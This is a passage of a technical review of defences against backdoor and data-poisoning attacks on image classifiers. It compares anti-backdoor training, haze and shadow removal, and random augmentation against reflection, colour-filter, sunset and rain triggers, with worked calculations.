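Removing a planted backdoor leaves any weaknesses the network would have had without it. Tao, Wang and colleagues, in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 ordinary downloaded models for fixed changes to the input that reliably produce a chosen wrong answer. They used 20 known kinds of backdoor as a guide, including reflections, colour filters and the sunset style, and found 315 such weaknesses. Existing scanners found at most 65. Retraining the models against these weaknesses removed them and lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

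### Stopping the backdoor during training

Attention distillation works less well on the sunset style. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with this style, and the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. Attention distillation cut the success rate to 35%, mode connectivity repair to 39%, and pruning with fine-tuning to 78%.

Their own defence works during training. Like the filters based on training loss, it relies on networks learning a trigger faster than ordinary objects. For the first 20 of 100 passes through the data, the program pushes an image's loss back up whenever it drops below 0.5. This keeps ordinary images from reaching a very low loss, while many poisoned ones still do. The program then takes the 1% of images with the lowest loss and trains the network to stop assigning them their given labels, while it continues to learn from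 the rest.

When the poisoning rate is 10%, the 1% sample can contain at most a tenth of the poisoned images. Most of the poison therefore stays in the training data, but unlearning the sample is enough to break the link between the trigger and the target class. The sunset attack's success rate fell to 5.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 82.5% to 79.8%.

Li and colleagues did not test reflections. The most similar trigger they tried was a second image blended into the whole picture, and their method left that attack with success rates of 16% to 25% on three datasets. They think such triggers are hard to isolate because they look like the natural flaws in clean images. They say the same of the stripes, but the method cut the stripe attack's success rate to about 5% or less on all three datasets, so a natural appearance can't be the whole explanation. The stripe attack left the labels correct,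 so the method might also work on clean-label reflections.

The comparison makes the defences look somewhat stronger than they are. Li and colleagues trained the undefended networks without augmentation, because augmentation weakens backdoors, but trained the defended ones with random cropping, flipping and masking. Some of the drop in each attack success rate may therefore come from augmentation.

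Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, reverse the idea by training a network to learn the backdoor as strongly as possible and ordinary images as poorly as possible. They mark an image as suspect if this network gives its label a probability above one half. They then use an earlier version of the network to recover clean images wrongly marked as suspect, and train a new network on all the images judged clean. The attack success rate stayed below 2% in every case they tested. One of their six attacks used a blended image as its trigger, but none used a reflection, weather effect or change of light.

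### Would removing rain, haze or shadows work?

The ImageNet result suggests that removing an effect can work as a defence when the removal program suits the pictures. How well this would work for other effects depends partly on how accurately a program can reverse them.

Fog shows the difficulty. Take the dark pixel of brightness 0.2 that fog raised to 0.64, where the transmission was 0.37 and the fog's own brightness 0.9. A program that knows these values can reverse the fog equation and recover 0.2. If it estimates the transmission as 0.5, it gets

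$$\frac{0.64 - 0.9 \times 0.5}{0.5} = 0.38,$$

so nearly half of the fog's effect on that pixel remains. If the leftover haze appears mainly on poisoned images, the network could learn it as the trigger instead. A shadow-removal program could similarly leave a faint edge where the shadow ended.

The owner should therefore run the same program on the training images and on every image the network later receives. If only the training images are cleaned, the backdoor may not form, but the network won't have been trained on real rain or fog. Cleaning only the later images leaves the backdoor in the network, and an imperfectly removed effect could still activate it.

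### Training with random weather, reflections and colours

An owner could instead add the effect at random to correctly labelled images of every class. Suppose a dataset has 13 equal classes, and an attacker has put reflections on 20% of the target class. If no other images have reflections, every reflected image has the target label. The owner then adds reflections to a random half of all the images, so that 60% of the target class and 50% of each other class have them. The share of reflected images with the target label falls to

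$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 12 \times 0.5} \approx 9\%,$$

barely above the 7.7% that chance would give.

This defence works only if the network can't distinguish the owner's reflections from the attacker's. Jiang and colleagues' coloured-filter and colour-shift backdoors survived random colour changes in the training data. Refool should be easier to counter this way because it uses many different reflections, so random reflections are more likely to resemble them.

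General-purpose augmentation had mixed results in tests on reflections. Liu and colleagues used random cropping and rotation on the signs and faces, and the attack still worked. *Neural Attention Distillation* reports that masking out small squares during fine-tuning left the attack with a success rate of 91.9%, while mixup cut it to 8.8%. Mixup lays one picture over another, much as a reflection does, so it could plausibly teach a network to ignore reflections.

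The mixup figure of 8.76% may be a copying error and should be checked. The figure for mode connectivity repair is identical, and the two clean accuracies, 77.84% and 78.84%, differ in only one digit. The 87% that Liu and colleagues found with mixup doesn't show whether the figure is wrong, because they retrained on poisoned data instead of fine-tuning on clean data.

The best evidence on rain is that Sun and colleagues' crowd-counting models learned to ignore it when trained on rainy pictures with true counts. The training set had no rainy pictures with false counts, so the result doesn't show how many correctly labelled rainy pictures an owner would need to outweigh an attacker's poisoned ones. An experiment could test this by keeping the number of poisoned pictures fixed and gradually adding correctly labelled rainy ones, using both the attacker's rain picture and different ones.
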